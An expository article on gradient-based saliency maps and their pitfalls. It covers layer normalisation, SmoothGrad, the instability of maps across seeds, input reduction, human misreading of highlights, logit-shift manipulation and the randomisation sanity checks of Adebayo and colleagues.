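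Researchers who study the inside of language models use the same approximation. Measuring the effect of replacing an internal feature takes a separate run for each feature, so they estimate the effect by multiplying the feature's gradient by the size of the change. To make the estimate more accurate, *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) averages the gradient over ten points between the original value and zero. This gives up some of the speed to cover the whole change.

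### What layer normalisation does to gradient times input

Division causes the opposite problem to multiplication. Because a normalisation layer divides a token's vector by its spread, doubling the vector leaves the layer's output unchanged. If x is the vector entering the layer and f is the model's output as a function of x, then

f(cx) = f(x) for every c > 0

The left side doesn't change with c, so its derivative with respect to c is zero. By the chain rule that derivative is ∇f(cx) · x, and setting c = 1 gives

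∇f(x) · x = 0

This dot product is the gradient-times-input score. It is zero for every token, however much the model relies on it.

Three conditions must hold for the result to be exact. The gradient must be taken with respect to the vector that enters the normalisation. That vector must reach the rest of the model only through the normalisation, with no residual connection around it. The small constant ε that the layer adds to the variance must be zero.

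For example, suppose a token's vector is x = (1, 1, −1, −1). Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, so normalisation doesn't change it. If the model's output is the first normalised number, which is 1, the gradient is (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0). The gradient's L2 norm is 0.71, which shows that the token affects the output, but its dot product with x is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

The factor from Ali and colleagues, 1 − Var/(Var + ε), is consistent with this because it is zero when ε is zero. The explicit formula for the layer's gradient in *Observable Propagation* (2023) also supports this, because it contains a projection that removes any component along the centred input.

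In that formula, the gradient is also inversely proportional to the length of the centred vector. Doubling the vector to x = (2, 2, −2, −2) leaves the output unchanged but shrinks the gradient to (0.25, −0.25, 0, 0), half its previous norm. A map of gradient norms can therefore favour tokens with short vectors.

When ε isn't zero, the factor that Ali and colleagues derived can be applied to one token at a time, so gradient times input just before the layer equals ε/(Var + ε) times the score just after it. In exact arithmetic, these tiny scores before the layer could still rank the tokens sensibly if the tokens had similar variances. But ε may be as small as 10⁻¹², and 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding errors can be larger than the scores.

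BERT adds a further complication. Before its first normalisation layer, it adds a position vector p and a segment vector s to the word's embedding x. The zero then applies to the sum of the three:

g · (x + p + s) = 0, and therefore g · x = −g · (p + s)

Software that multiplies the gradient by the word's embedding alone therefore gets a nonzero score. But this score, which the map uses to rank words, measures how the gradient lines up with two vectors that would be the same for any other word in that position.

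Integrated gradients has the same problem if its baseline sets the whole vector to zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.000001, the normalised vector reaches 99.9% of its final length only 2% of the way along the path. A 50-step sum that takes its first sample there misses nearly all of the change in the output. A mask-token baseline avoids this because the path then changes the vector's direction as well as its length.

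To measure how much the normalisation problem matters, Ali and colleagues started with sentences made up entirely of unknown tokens. They restored the real words in order of their scores and recorded the probability of the correct class as they did so. On short film reviews, the area under the probability curve was 0.664 for a random order and 0.847 for gradient times input. Treating the attention weights as constants in the backward pass raised the gradient times input figure to 0.855, treating the spread in the normalisation layers as a constant raised it to 0.907, and doing both raised it to 0.908. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the normalisation layers. Gradient times input still did far better than a random order, so its scores in these models were informative.

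The benefit may not carry over to every kind of input. Mehri and colleagues made similar repairs to an image transformer, and the average for gradient times input on their deletion test rose only from 37.0 to 38.1. Random scores averaged 26.9. A method that combines gradient-times-input scores from all layers improved much more, from 48.1 to 62.8.

### What averaging can and cannot cure

SmoothGrad averages gradients to cancel their erratic part and keep the steady part. If the erratic parts are independent, averaging over 30 copies shrinks them by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, which makes SmoothGrad a reasonable treatment for shattered gradients. With many copies, the average approaches the gradient of a blurred version of the model, so the map describes the model's behaviour around the input rather than at the exact input.

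Averaging helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough to move the input out of the flat region. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a slope of 1 below x = 1 and is flat above it. At x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 almost never moves the input below 1, so the averaged gradient stays at 0. With a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1, and the averaged gradient is about 0.16. But noise that large may move a text's embeddings far from those of any real words.

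The averaged gradient is also still a slope, so it measures the effect of a small step rather than of a whole word. Averaging doesn't solve the problem with layer normalisation either. If the software multiplies each copy's gradient by that copy's own vector, every product is zero and so is the average.

If the software averages gradient norms instead of gradient vectors, as *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) does, gradients that point in opposite directions don't cancel. A token whose gradient is large but erratic therefore keeps a high score.

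### How much the maps move

Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured how much integrated gradients maps changed on a BERT film-review classifier when each embedding number changed by at most 0.02. They took the largest change over five attempts for each text and averaged it over ten texts. The average was 0.33 for the usual method and 0.03 for a version that doesn't multiply by the difference between input and baseline. This suggests that the multiplication contributed more to the instability than the averaged gradient did. But ten texts is a small sample, and for one sentence they show separately, the usual method changed less than the other version (0.55 against 0.81).

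Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, made larger changes that should still not change the model's reasoning. They tested transformer language models and two types of recurrent ones, LSTM and QRNN. In one test they swapped nouns without changing their gender, turning "The nun bought the son a gift because" into "The woman bought the boy a gift because", and compared the maps for the pronoun that follows. In the other, they trained a smaller model to imitate the original and compared the two models' maps of the same news text for the choice between a singular and a plural verb. All the maps used the dot product to reduce gradients to word scores. The table gives the average correlation between the two maps (1 is a perfect match) when the model chose a feminine pronoun or the correct verb form.

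| Model and change | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, nouns swapped | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Transformer, smaller copy | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| LSTM, nouns swapped | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| LSTM, smaller copy | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| QRNN, nouns swapped | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| QRNN, smaller copy | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad made the transformer's maps much more stable and the QRNN's much less stable. Ding and Koehn therefore advise testing a method on the exact model being explained. Low correlations aren't entirely due to the method, since a model may treat "nun" and "woman" differently, and a 4-layer copy of a 16-layer transformer may reach the same answers in another way.

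Retraining with a different random seed is a milder change. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers on the same data and from the same pretrained language model, varying only the random starting weights of the layers on top. For texts that both classifiers labelled alike, they compared the top quarter of tokens from each map, dividing the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. Identical sets score 100% and random ones about 14%.

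Over four datasets and four pretrained models, the overlap for the gradient norm averaged 68%, which means that the two maps shared about four in five of their top tokens. SmoothGrad did no better, averaging 67%, and integrated gradients averaged 56%. The overlap for the gradient norm varied widely, from 47% for RoBERTa on long film reviews to 81% for DistilBERT on biographies.

Zafar and colleagues call such pairs of models functionally equivalent because they give nearly all texts the same label. This is a weaker condition than computing the same function, which would make their gradients identical. Some of the disagreement between their maps may therefore reflect real differences between the models. In a review with several negative adjectives, one classifier might depend more on "tedious" and the other on "boring". Both maps could then be faithful, although two users would get different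 explanations for the same label.

Other explanation methods are also sensitive to the seed. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) compared ten BERT classifiers trained with different seeds and reports that its own method, which tracks how tokens mix from layer to layer, was more robust than gradients. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) found that maps based on attention weights overlapped by only 33% to 44% between seeds for ordinary models. Training the models to be more robust raised the overlap to between 41% and 56% with the same explanation method, so at least part of the instability came from the models.

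## How can a map look right and say little about the model?

A short program could check each word of a film review against a list of sentiment words and colour the matches. Its maps would have none of the noise described so far. They would never change with the random seed, and "tedious" would light up where a reader expects it to. But they would be the same for every classifier, even one with random weights, because the program never runs a classifier. (Adebayo and colleagues made a similar comparison for images, using an edge detector.)

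A well-trained sentiment classifier probably relies on words such as "tedious", so a faithful map will often highlight them. But a simple list of sentiment words would highlight them whatever the classifier does, so a highlighted "tedious" is weak evidence that a map is faithful.

Disagreement with human judgement is also weak evidence that a map misrepresents the model. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) describes a question-answering model trained on passages paired with questions. The model could still give the same answers when the experimenters replaced the questions with empty strings. A faithful map of such a model might highlight none of the question, while a person marking the important words would mark some of it.

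### Untrained models as a control

One way to find out how much human agreement is worth is to measure it for models that have learned nothing. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, did this with three datasets in which people had marked the words that justified each label:

- In e-SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The pairs average 27 tokens, of which people marked about 5.
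- The film reviews average 835 tokens, with 56 marked.
- The tweets, which a model labels by sentiment, average about 20 tokens, with 10 marked.

For each dataset, they trained five copies each of a CNN (a network that looks at short runs of words), an LSTM and BERT, and made five more copies of each with random weights. On the sentence pairs, the trained BERT models averaged an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.89, compared with 0.17 for the untrained ones.

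They measured agreement with average precision. Suppose a person marks "sometimes" and "tedious" in "a sometimes tedious film", and a map ranks these words first and third. Precision is 1 at the first rank, where the only word so far is marked, and 0.67 at the third, where two of the three words are marked. The average precision is the mean of these two values, 0.83. The score expected by chance depends on what share of the words people marked. Random saliency scores had an average precision of 0.57 on the tweets, where people had marked about half the tokens, but 0.08 on the film reviews.

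The table shows the results for BERT, with the trained models first and the untrained ones second. "L2" is the L2 norm of a token's numbers, and "mean" is their average. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient component by the matching embedding component before taking the norm or the mean.

| Map | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.614 / 0.255 | 0.187 / 0.079 | 0.725 / 0.499 |
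| Gradient times input, L2 | 0.624 / 0.254 | 0.193 / 0.079 | 0.774 / 0.499 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.356 / 0.280 | 0.118 / 0.083 | 0.620 / 0.558 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 | 0.615 / 0.255 | 0.189 / 0.079 | 0.726 / 0.498 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.340 / 0.281 | 0.109 / 0.086 | 0.589 / 0.567 |
| Random scores | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |

For two of the methods, averaging removed most of the trained model's advantage over an untrained one. In some results for the other networks, trained models agreed with people less than untrained ones did. With the CNN, this happened for averaged guided backpropagation on all three datasets (0.269 trained against 0.299 untrained on the sentence pairs). With the LSTM, it happened for averaged gradient times input on tweets (0.570 trained against 0.601 untrained).

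Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the averaged plain gradient scored 0.614 on the sentence pairs and its L2 norm scored 0.615. The similar scores would make sense if the software took absolute values before averaging, since the mean would then be the L1 norm divided by a constant.

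The average for gradient times input, on the other hand, is the dot product from the earlier sections divided by the number of components, so it ranks the tokens exactly as the ordinary signed score does. The poor result therefore applies to a very common method, and layer normalisation may explain some of it in BERT.

On the sentence pairs, the untrained LSTMs' plain-gradient maps scored 0.41 for agreement with people, well above the 0.30 for random scores. On film reviews, they scored 0.106, nearly the same as the trained LSTMs' 0.108. Some of the agreement must therefore come from something other than training, such as the network's design or the position of the marked words.

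### Masking and consistency

Two of the study's other measures did not use human markings. They are closer to the definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which requires, as one of two conditions, that the scores predict the effect of intervening on the input to within a set tolerance.

In the masking test, Atanasova and colleagues masked the top 10% of tokens, then the top 20%, and so on up to 100%. They recorded the model's performance at each step and took the area under the curve. A lower area is better, because it means that performance fell early. These are the results for BERT:

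| Map | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L2 | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Gradient times input, L2 | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 53.4 | 67.7 | 57.6 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Random scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

On the sentence pairs and tweets, the L2 maps highlighted words that mattered to the model, while averaged gradient times input did about as well as chance. On film reviews, no method clearly beat random scores, and masking the words highlighted by the plain-gradient maps did no more damage than masking random ones. Yet those maps had matched the human markings more than twice as well as random scores did, so a reader would have found them sensible.

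This doesn't prove the maps were unfaithful. A review of 835 tokens usually repeats its verdict, so masking a tenth of it may leave plenty of evidence behind. The results also varied a lot between the five trained copies, with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

The LSTM on film reviews shows the reverse. Its maps matched human markings hardly better than an untrained network's did. But masking tokens by the L2 norm of the plain gradient gave an area of 36.2, compared with 45.0 when masking by scores from setting one token at a time to zero. The lower area shows that the tokens with high gradient scores mattered to this model, although the comparison with human markings gave almost no sign of this.

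Atanasova and colleagues' "rationale consistency" measure compares pairs of models with the same architecture. If two models process a text in similar ways, their maps of it should be similar. For each text, the test computes the distance between the two models' internal activations and the distance between their maps. The score is the rank correlation between these two distances over all the texts. The pairs include untrained models so that, in some pairs, the two models process the text very differently.

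On the sentence pairs, the L2 norm of the plain gradient scored 0.30 for BERT, 0.66 for the LSTM and 0.82 for the CNN, while averaged gradient times input scored −0.10, 0.03 and 0.14. On film reviews with BERT, however, averaged gradient times input had the highest score of any method, 0.43. Random saliency values also reached 0.43 on film reviews with the CNN. Random values cannot depend on how a model works, so a high score on this measure isn't enough to show that a map depends on it.

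Atanasova and colleagues also measured whether similar texts received similar maps and how well the maps predicted the model's confidence. Averaged over all five measures, a gradient method came first or second for all nine combinations of model and dataset, and LIME came first for two of them. This favours gradient methods, which also take much less compute. But one of the five measures is agreement with people, so a method's rank depends partly on whether its maps look right.

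### Fragments that satisfy the model

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, studied the lowest-scoring words in saliency maps, whereas most tests focus on the highest-scoring ones. They defined a word's importance as the fall in the probability of the model's original answer when that word is removed. They estimated this fall with gradient times input, and report that it selected the same words for removal as the exact calculation. Their procedure, input reduction, removes the least important word, recomputes the scores and repeats for as long as the model's answer stays the same. They also searched over several removal orders to find the shortest possible remaining input.

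The words left after input reduction rarely made sense as a reason for the answer, as they should if the scores identify the words the answer depends on. For a passage on the inventor Nikola Tesla, input reduction cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

An average of 2.3 words remained in these reading questions, 1.5 in the second sentence of sentence pairs and 2.3 in questions about pictures. People scored 32 (F1) on the reduced reading questions, against 81 on the full ones. Their accuracy on the picture questions fell from 76% to 41%. When other people chose between a reduced question and one with words removed at random, the split was close to even for most of the tasks.

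In a second example, the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" came with a passage that names the practice grounds of two teams. The gradient scored "Broncos" as the least important word, so Feng and colleagues removed it first. A reader could no longer tell which team the question was about, but the model still gave the correct answer and remained confident. A map that left "Broncos" blank would look wrong to a reader, but they argue that the map would be correct and that the fault lies in the model, which makes little use of the word.

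The fragments also show a problem with sufficiency, a common test of faithfulness. *Towards Transparent AI* explains that sufficiency measures whether the highlighted words alone are enough for the model to reproduce its decision. The word "did" easily passes this test, but that hardly shows that the model relied on "did" to answer the full question. Input reduction left the passage untouched, so the model may have found the answer in the passage with almost no help from the question.

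Feng and colleagues explain the results mainly by overconfidence. Ordinary training doesn't lower a model's confidence on meaningless inputs, so its confidence can stay high after the words that gave the input its meaning are removed. They trained the models further to be as uncertain as possible on reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal questions hardly changed, while the average length of reduced reading questions rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words and human scores on them rose from 32 to 52. Training on randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect.

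The maps could also change sharply during the reduction. In one question about a company that won a free advertisement, removing one supposedly minor word turned "advertisement" from the most important word at the second step into the least important at the third. These maps came from leaving words out one at a time, so gradients are not the only source of the instability.

Some reduced texts still make sense. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) applied input reduction to BERT models that judge the sentiment towards one aspect of a product or service, and most of the reduced examples it discusses could be interpreted sensibly. That version always kept the words naming the aspect, and it chose which words to remove by the actual fall in probability. A sentiment judgement may also need fewer words than a question does.

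### What readers see in the highlights

Even a faithful map can mislead if people misread it. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences with coloured words and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one of the words had been to the model. The colours were random, so any pattern in the ratings that the colours didn't explain had to come from the readers or the display.

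Colour had by far the largest effect, but people also gave higher ratings to longer words, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured box. They gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences, and higher ratings to words with strongly positive or negative sentiment, whatever their colour. Schuff and colleagues think that people partly rated how important a word seemed to them, which is easier than judging how important it was to the model. One participant gave a full stop a 3 "even though the AI coded it as red color", because a full stop didn't seem important.

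The effect of word length reappeared in a German study about fact-checking and in another English study that used real integrated gradients scores, but the effect of sentiment did not reappear in the English study. Showing the scores as bars instead of coloured boxes removed the effect of word length.

The colours of neighbouring words also affect how readers rate a word. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with Wikipedia sentences. When the colours were random, a strongly coloured "New" could raise the rating of "York", because the two words form a phrase, while a strongly coloured neighbour outside the phrase tended to lower it.

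Expectations also affect experiments that compare methods. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, asked people to predict a model's answers to reading questions. Some saw no highlights, while others saw the ten highest-scoring tokens from the plain gradient or from integrated gradients. One BERT model answered questions in the normal way. Another had learned to answer with the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. The table shows how often people predicted the model's answer.

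| Model | No highlights | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Silly rule | 16% | 69% | 58% |

Integrated gradients looked better than the plain gradient with the normal model, but the plain gradient did better with the silly rule, where common sense was no help. Someone who tested only the normal model would therefore have chosen the wrong method for discovering strange behaviour. The results are also evidence for gradient maps, since both kinds helped people notice a rule they otherwise missed. However, the highlights may only have marked the answer in the passage, which would make the answer easier to predict without explaining how the model found it.

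People can rate a map as helpful when it isn't. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) had 136 participants judge answers from a question-answering system that was wrong half the time. Participants found highlights made by people more helpful than those from integrated gradients or LRP. But the more they trusted the system and the more helpful they found its explanations, the worse they did at the task. The integrated gradients group rated its explanations lowest and performed best, although the differences in performance between groups were not statistically significant. Distrusting the system was bound to help when half its answers were wrong. The correlation might be weaker for a more accurate system, but a convincing highlight would still be harmful when it supported a wrong answer.

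### The same probabilities with a different map

The earlier section on formulas noted that adding 5 to every logit leaves a softmax model's probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, take this further by adding a quantity that varies with the input. Let g(x) be any function of the input, and add it to every class's logit:

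new fᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) + g(x)

The log-probability of class i is

log pᵢ = fᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Adding g to every logit raises both terms by g, so g cancels out and the new model gives the same probabilities as the old one for every input. But the gradient of a single logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g. Since g can be any differentiable function of the input, the map can be made to show any pattern.

In a toy classifier, x₁ stands for "tedious" and x₂ for "film", both with the value 1. The logit for "negative" is 2x₁ and the logit for "positive" is 0, so the probability of "negative" is 0.88. Adding g = 10x₂ to both logits leaves the probability at 0.88, but "film" now scores highest in the map of the "negative" logit. The table shows the gradient for each word with four choices of the output to explain.

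| Output to explain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for "negative" | (2, 0) | (2, 10) |
| Probability of "negative" | (0.21, 0) | (0.21, 0) |
| Log-probability of "negative" | (0.24, 0) | (0.24, 0) |
| "Negative" logit minus "positive" logit | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

Adding g changes the map only if the map explains a single logit. g cancels in the probability, the log-probability (which is the training loss with its sign reversed) and the difference between two logits. A two-class model with one logit and a sigmoid is an exception, because its probability determines its logit. Integrated gradients has the same problem if it explains a single logit. With a baseline of zero, "film" would gain a score of 10.

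*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the effect on a real image classifier. The heat maps were meant to locate a football. After an alteration of this kind, those computed from the logits were badly distorted, while those computed from the softmax outputs did not change.

Someone has to build such an alteration on purpose, so it doesn't show that ordinary models have misleading logit maps. But the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly favour one g over another. The part of a logit's gradient that all classes share could therefore be large even in an ordinary model.

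The other outputs also have weaknesses. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapid wave, ε sin(mx), to the loss changes its value by at most ε but its slope by as much as mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss hardly changes, while its slope can change by 10. Unlike the shift in the logits, this slightly alters the model's probabilities. A rapid wave could also distort the gradient of the difference between two logits. The gradients of the loss and the probability are both close to zero when a model is very confident, so noise left over from training can dominate them.

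Deletion tests have the same problem if they measure the fall in a single logit, so Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the fall in probability or accuracy instead. The masking test of Atanasova and colleagues meets this standard because it tracked the models' classification performance.

Logit gradients could be anything, yet they often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of the data, in which a high logit for a class means that the input is typical of that class. The gradient would then show what makes the input typical. In a negative film review, that could include the word "film", which is just as typical of positive reviews and so doesn't help distinguish the two.

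Researchers tested the idea on small photographs by training two classifiers, one with logits that matched the data better and one with logits that matched it worse. The first had clearer gradient maps and the second had noisier ones. They then used each model's maps to choose unimportant pixels to delete from the input of one ordinary classifier. The better-matched model's maps identified unimportant pixels more accurately than the ordinary classifier's own gradients did.

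## What are the randomisation tests, and which methods failed them on images?

Atanasova and colleagues compared the maps of trained and untrained models by measuring how well each agreed with people. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced two tests that compare the maps with each other, which is a more direct check. One replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, and the other retrains the model on shuffled labels.

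One of their examples is an X-ray of a child's bones. They had trained an image network, Inception v4, to estimate children's ages in months from such X-rays, which came from a contest. Guided backpropagation, which blocks negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced a crisp map of the X-ray. They then replaced every weight in the network with a random number and computed the map again. The two maps were almost indistinguishable, although the randomised network could not estimate age.

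The tests are based on the idea that every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave its maps the same. A method cannot help with a task that depends on something its maps are invariant to. For example, a developer debugging a model is looking for a fault in what it has learned, all of which is held in the weights. If the maps stay the same whatever the weights are, they look the same with or without the fault.

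The argument for randomising labels is similar. Suppose a hospital randomly reassigns the diagnoses attached to its CT scans and trains a new model on the relabelled scans. If the new model's saliency maps match the original model's, the original maps cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

### Randomising the weights

The main version of the parameter randomisation test is cascading randomisation, which works down from the output layer:

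1. Compute the map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Replace the weights of the next layer down as well, compute the map again, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original one.

The order matters because the output layer turns the network's features into class scores. Once its weights are randomised, the predictions are meaningless, even though every other layer keeps its trained weights. A map that explains the prediction should therefore change at the first step.

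Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time, keeping the trained weights in the others. In a network with layers A, B and C from bottom to top, the cascade randomises C, then B and C, then all three, while the layer-by-layer version randomises only A, only B or only C. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, prefer the layer-by-layer version because it shows which layers the maps depend on. Wang and colleagues mention another option, shuffling a layer's trained weights, which keeps the same values but destroys their arrangement.

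Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascade on photographs using Inception v3, a classifier trained on the labelled collection ImageNet. Its layers come in blocks with several side-by-side filters, which are small grids of weights that slide over the image. The cascade therefore took 17 steps, one for each block. The researchers also tested two kinds of small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. One was a convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every patch of the image. It classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. The other was a plain network with layers of 2,500, 1,500 and 10 units, each connected to every unit in the layer below, and it classified 98.7% correctly. The researchers drew the random weights from a bell-shaped distribution with its tails cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

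Researchers still use the cascade for new models. For instance, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between its image model's maps before and after randomisation, and treats this as evidence that the maps highlight the regions the model uses. Hedström, Weber and colleagues re-examined the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024).

### Shuffling the labels

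The label randomisation test keeps the training pictures but shuffles their labels, so a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on the shuffled data until the networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training pictures. Nothing in a picture predicts its new label, so a network can only do this by memorising, which earlier work had shown to be easy for deep networks. On new pictures, these networks did no better than guessing.

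They then computed maps of the same test pictures for a network trained on the true labels and one trained on the shuffled labels. The main difference from the other test is that both networks have trained weights, but the second network's training gave it no information about how pictures relate to their true labels. This test needs a full round of training for each comparison, and they ran it only on the two sets of small pictures.

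### Four ways to compare two maps

Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map to run from −1 to 1 and used four similarity measures to check whether it had changed.

Two of the similarity measures are versions of the Spearman rank correlation, which replaces the scores in each map with their ranks and correlates the ranks. The signed version ranks the scores as they are, and the unsigned version ranks their absolute values. Suppose four pixels score 4, −3, 2 and −1 before randomisation and 4, 3, −2 and −1 afterwards. The unsigned correlation is 1, because every score has kept its size. The signed correlation is only 0.2, because two scores have changed sign. If the signs change at random across a large image, the signed correlation will be close to 0 while the unsigned one can stay at 1.

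The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures in small windows, and equals 1 if the pictures are identical. The last measure uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), where "gradient" means a change of brightness within the map, not the model's gradient. It divides each map into cells, records the directions in which brightness changes in each cell, and correlates the results for the two maps. Two maps with the same outlines therefore get a high HOG correlation.

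To check the measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared random noise with the maps of 50 ImageNet photographs. For the plain gradient, integrated gradients and gradient times input, all four measures averaged within 0.005 of zero. A clearly positive value after randomisation therefore suggests that some of the original map has survived.

But they did not set a pass mark. Sriram and Conati proposed one for SSIM, based on an older experiment in which people rated how similar pairs of images looked. They count a map as changed if its SSIM with the original is below 0.99. This is easy to meet, because values between 0.95 and 0.99 still count as "good" similarity on the scale they took it from. For a whole set of images, they average the change over all layers, so a method could pass even if its maps don't depend on most of the network. With ten layers, an SSIM of 1 for nine and 0.9 for the tenth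 would be just enough.

### What changed and what stayed

The table summarises what Adebayo and colleagues reported. One of the methods listed, GradCAM, is for convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer produces a set of coarse grids, each showing where in the image one feature appears. GradCAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class logit with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero.

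| Method | Weights randomised from the top | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit keeps positive scores |
| Integrated gradients and gradient times input | Outline stays, signs change | Outline stays, signs change |

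"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" concluded that the plain gradient and GradCAM passed, and that guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Guided GradCAM multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, so its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad maps made from plain gradients also changed substantially when the training labels were shuffled.

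The similarity scores are not always consistent with these results. When the blocks of Inception v3 were randomised, GradCAM's SSIM stayed near the top of the range, as did the SSIM of the two methods that failed. GradCAM maps are coarse and smooth, which may give any two of them a high structural similarity score.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell between the two groups. In their maps of a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and HOG correlation all reflected this resemblance, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Kokhlikyan and colleagues later found that this correlation was also close to zero for integrated gradients on an Inception model once the last layer was random, and that it stayed there for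 the rest of the cascade.

Adebayo and colleagues did not say whether these two methods passed. The answer depends on how someone uses the maps. Software that ranks pixels by signed score would get a completely different ranking from the randomised network, but a person looking at the map would see the same bird. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) notes that people may actually use the method by looking at the map, in which case a good numerical score would not be enough.

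Training a network on random labels gave a similar result. Its integrated gradients and gradient-times-input maps of a handwritten 0 still showed a clear 0. Adebayo and colleagues thought that an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) also found a visible 3 in the gradient-times-input map of a network trained on random labels, but a modified version of the method removed it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) dispute how much such results establish, because the choice of task can also affect whether the maps change.

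### A bug in the guided backpropagation results

The finding that guided backpropagation maps never change was too strong. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) repeated the parameter test and found that the maps do depend on the model's weights. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, also got different maps and confirmed that the reason was a bug in the 2018 code. The bug had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps identical when the cascade reached the early layers, which are closest to the image.

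The failure at the top of the network was not due to the bug. Sixt and colleagues found that guided backpropagation maps stayed the same when they randomised the last layer of VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) also used VGG-16, and found that changing the weights of the higher layers did not change the maps visually or numerically. With the bug corrected, then, guided backpropagation depends on the early layers but hardly at all on the late ones. This is still a serious failure, because the late layers determine which class the network predicts. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still gave guided backpropagation as their example of a method that fails such checks.

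### How multiplying by the input preserves the outline

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Background pixels in MNIST have a value of zero, so they score zero whatever the gradient is. The table uses invented numbers for a row of six pixels that crosses one stroke of a digit, with gradients for a trained network and a random one.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
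|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Trained gradient | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Trained map | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | −0.4 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Random gradient | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Random map | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0 |

Both maps colour pixels 3 to 5 and leave the rest blank, so both show the stroke. But pixels 3 and 4 have opposite signs in the two maps. This explains why the unsigned measures stayed high in the tests while the signed correlation fell to zero.

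Photographs have fewer zeros, so Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the effect also occurs there. They multiplied ImageNet photographs, pixel by pixel, by two unrelated sets of random numbers in place of gradients. The two products remained similar even when the random numbers differed drastically. They concluded that when gradients look noisy, as they usually do, a method that multiplies them by the input might mostly return the input.

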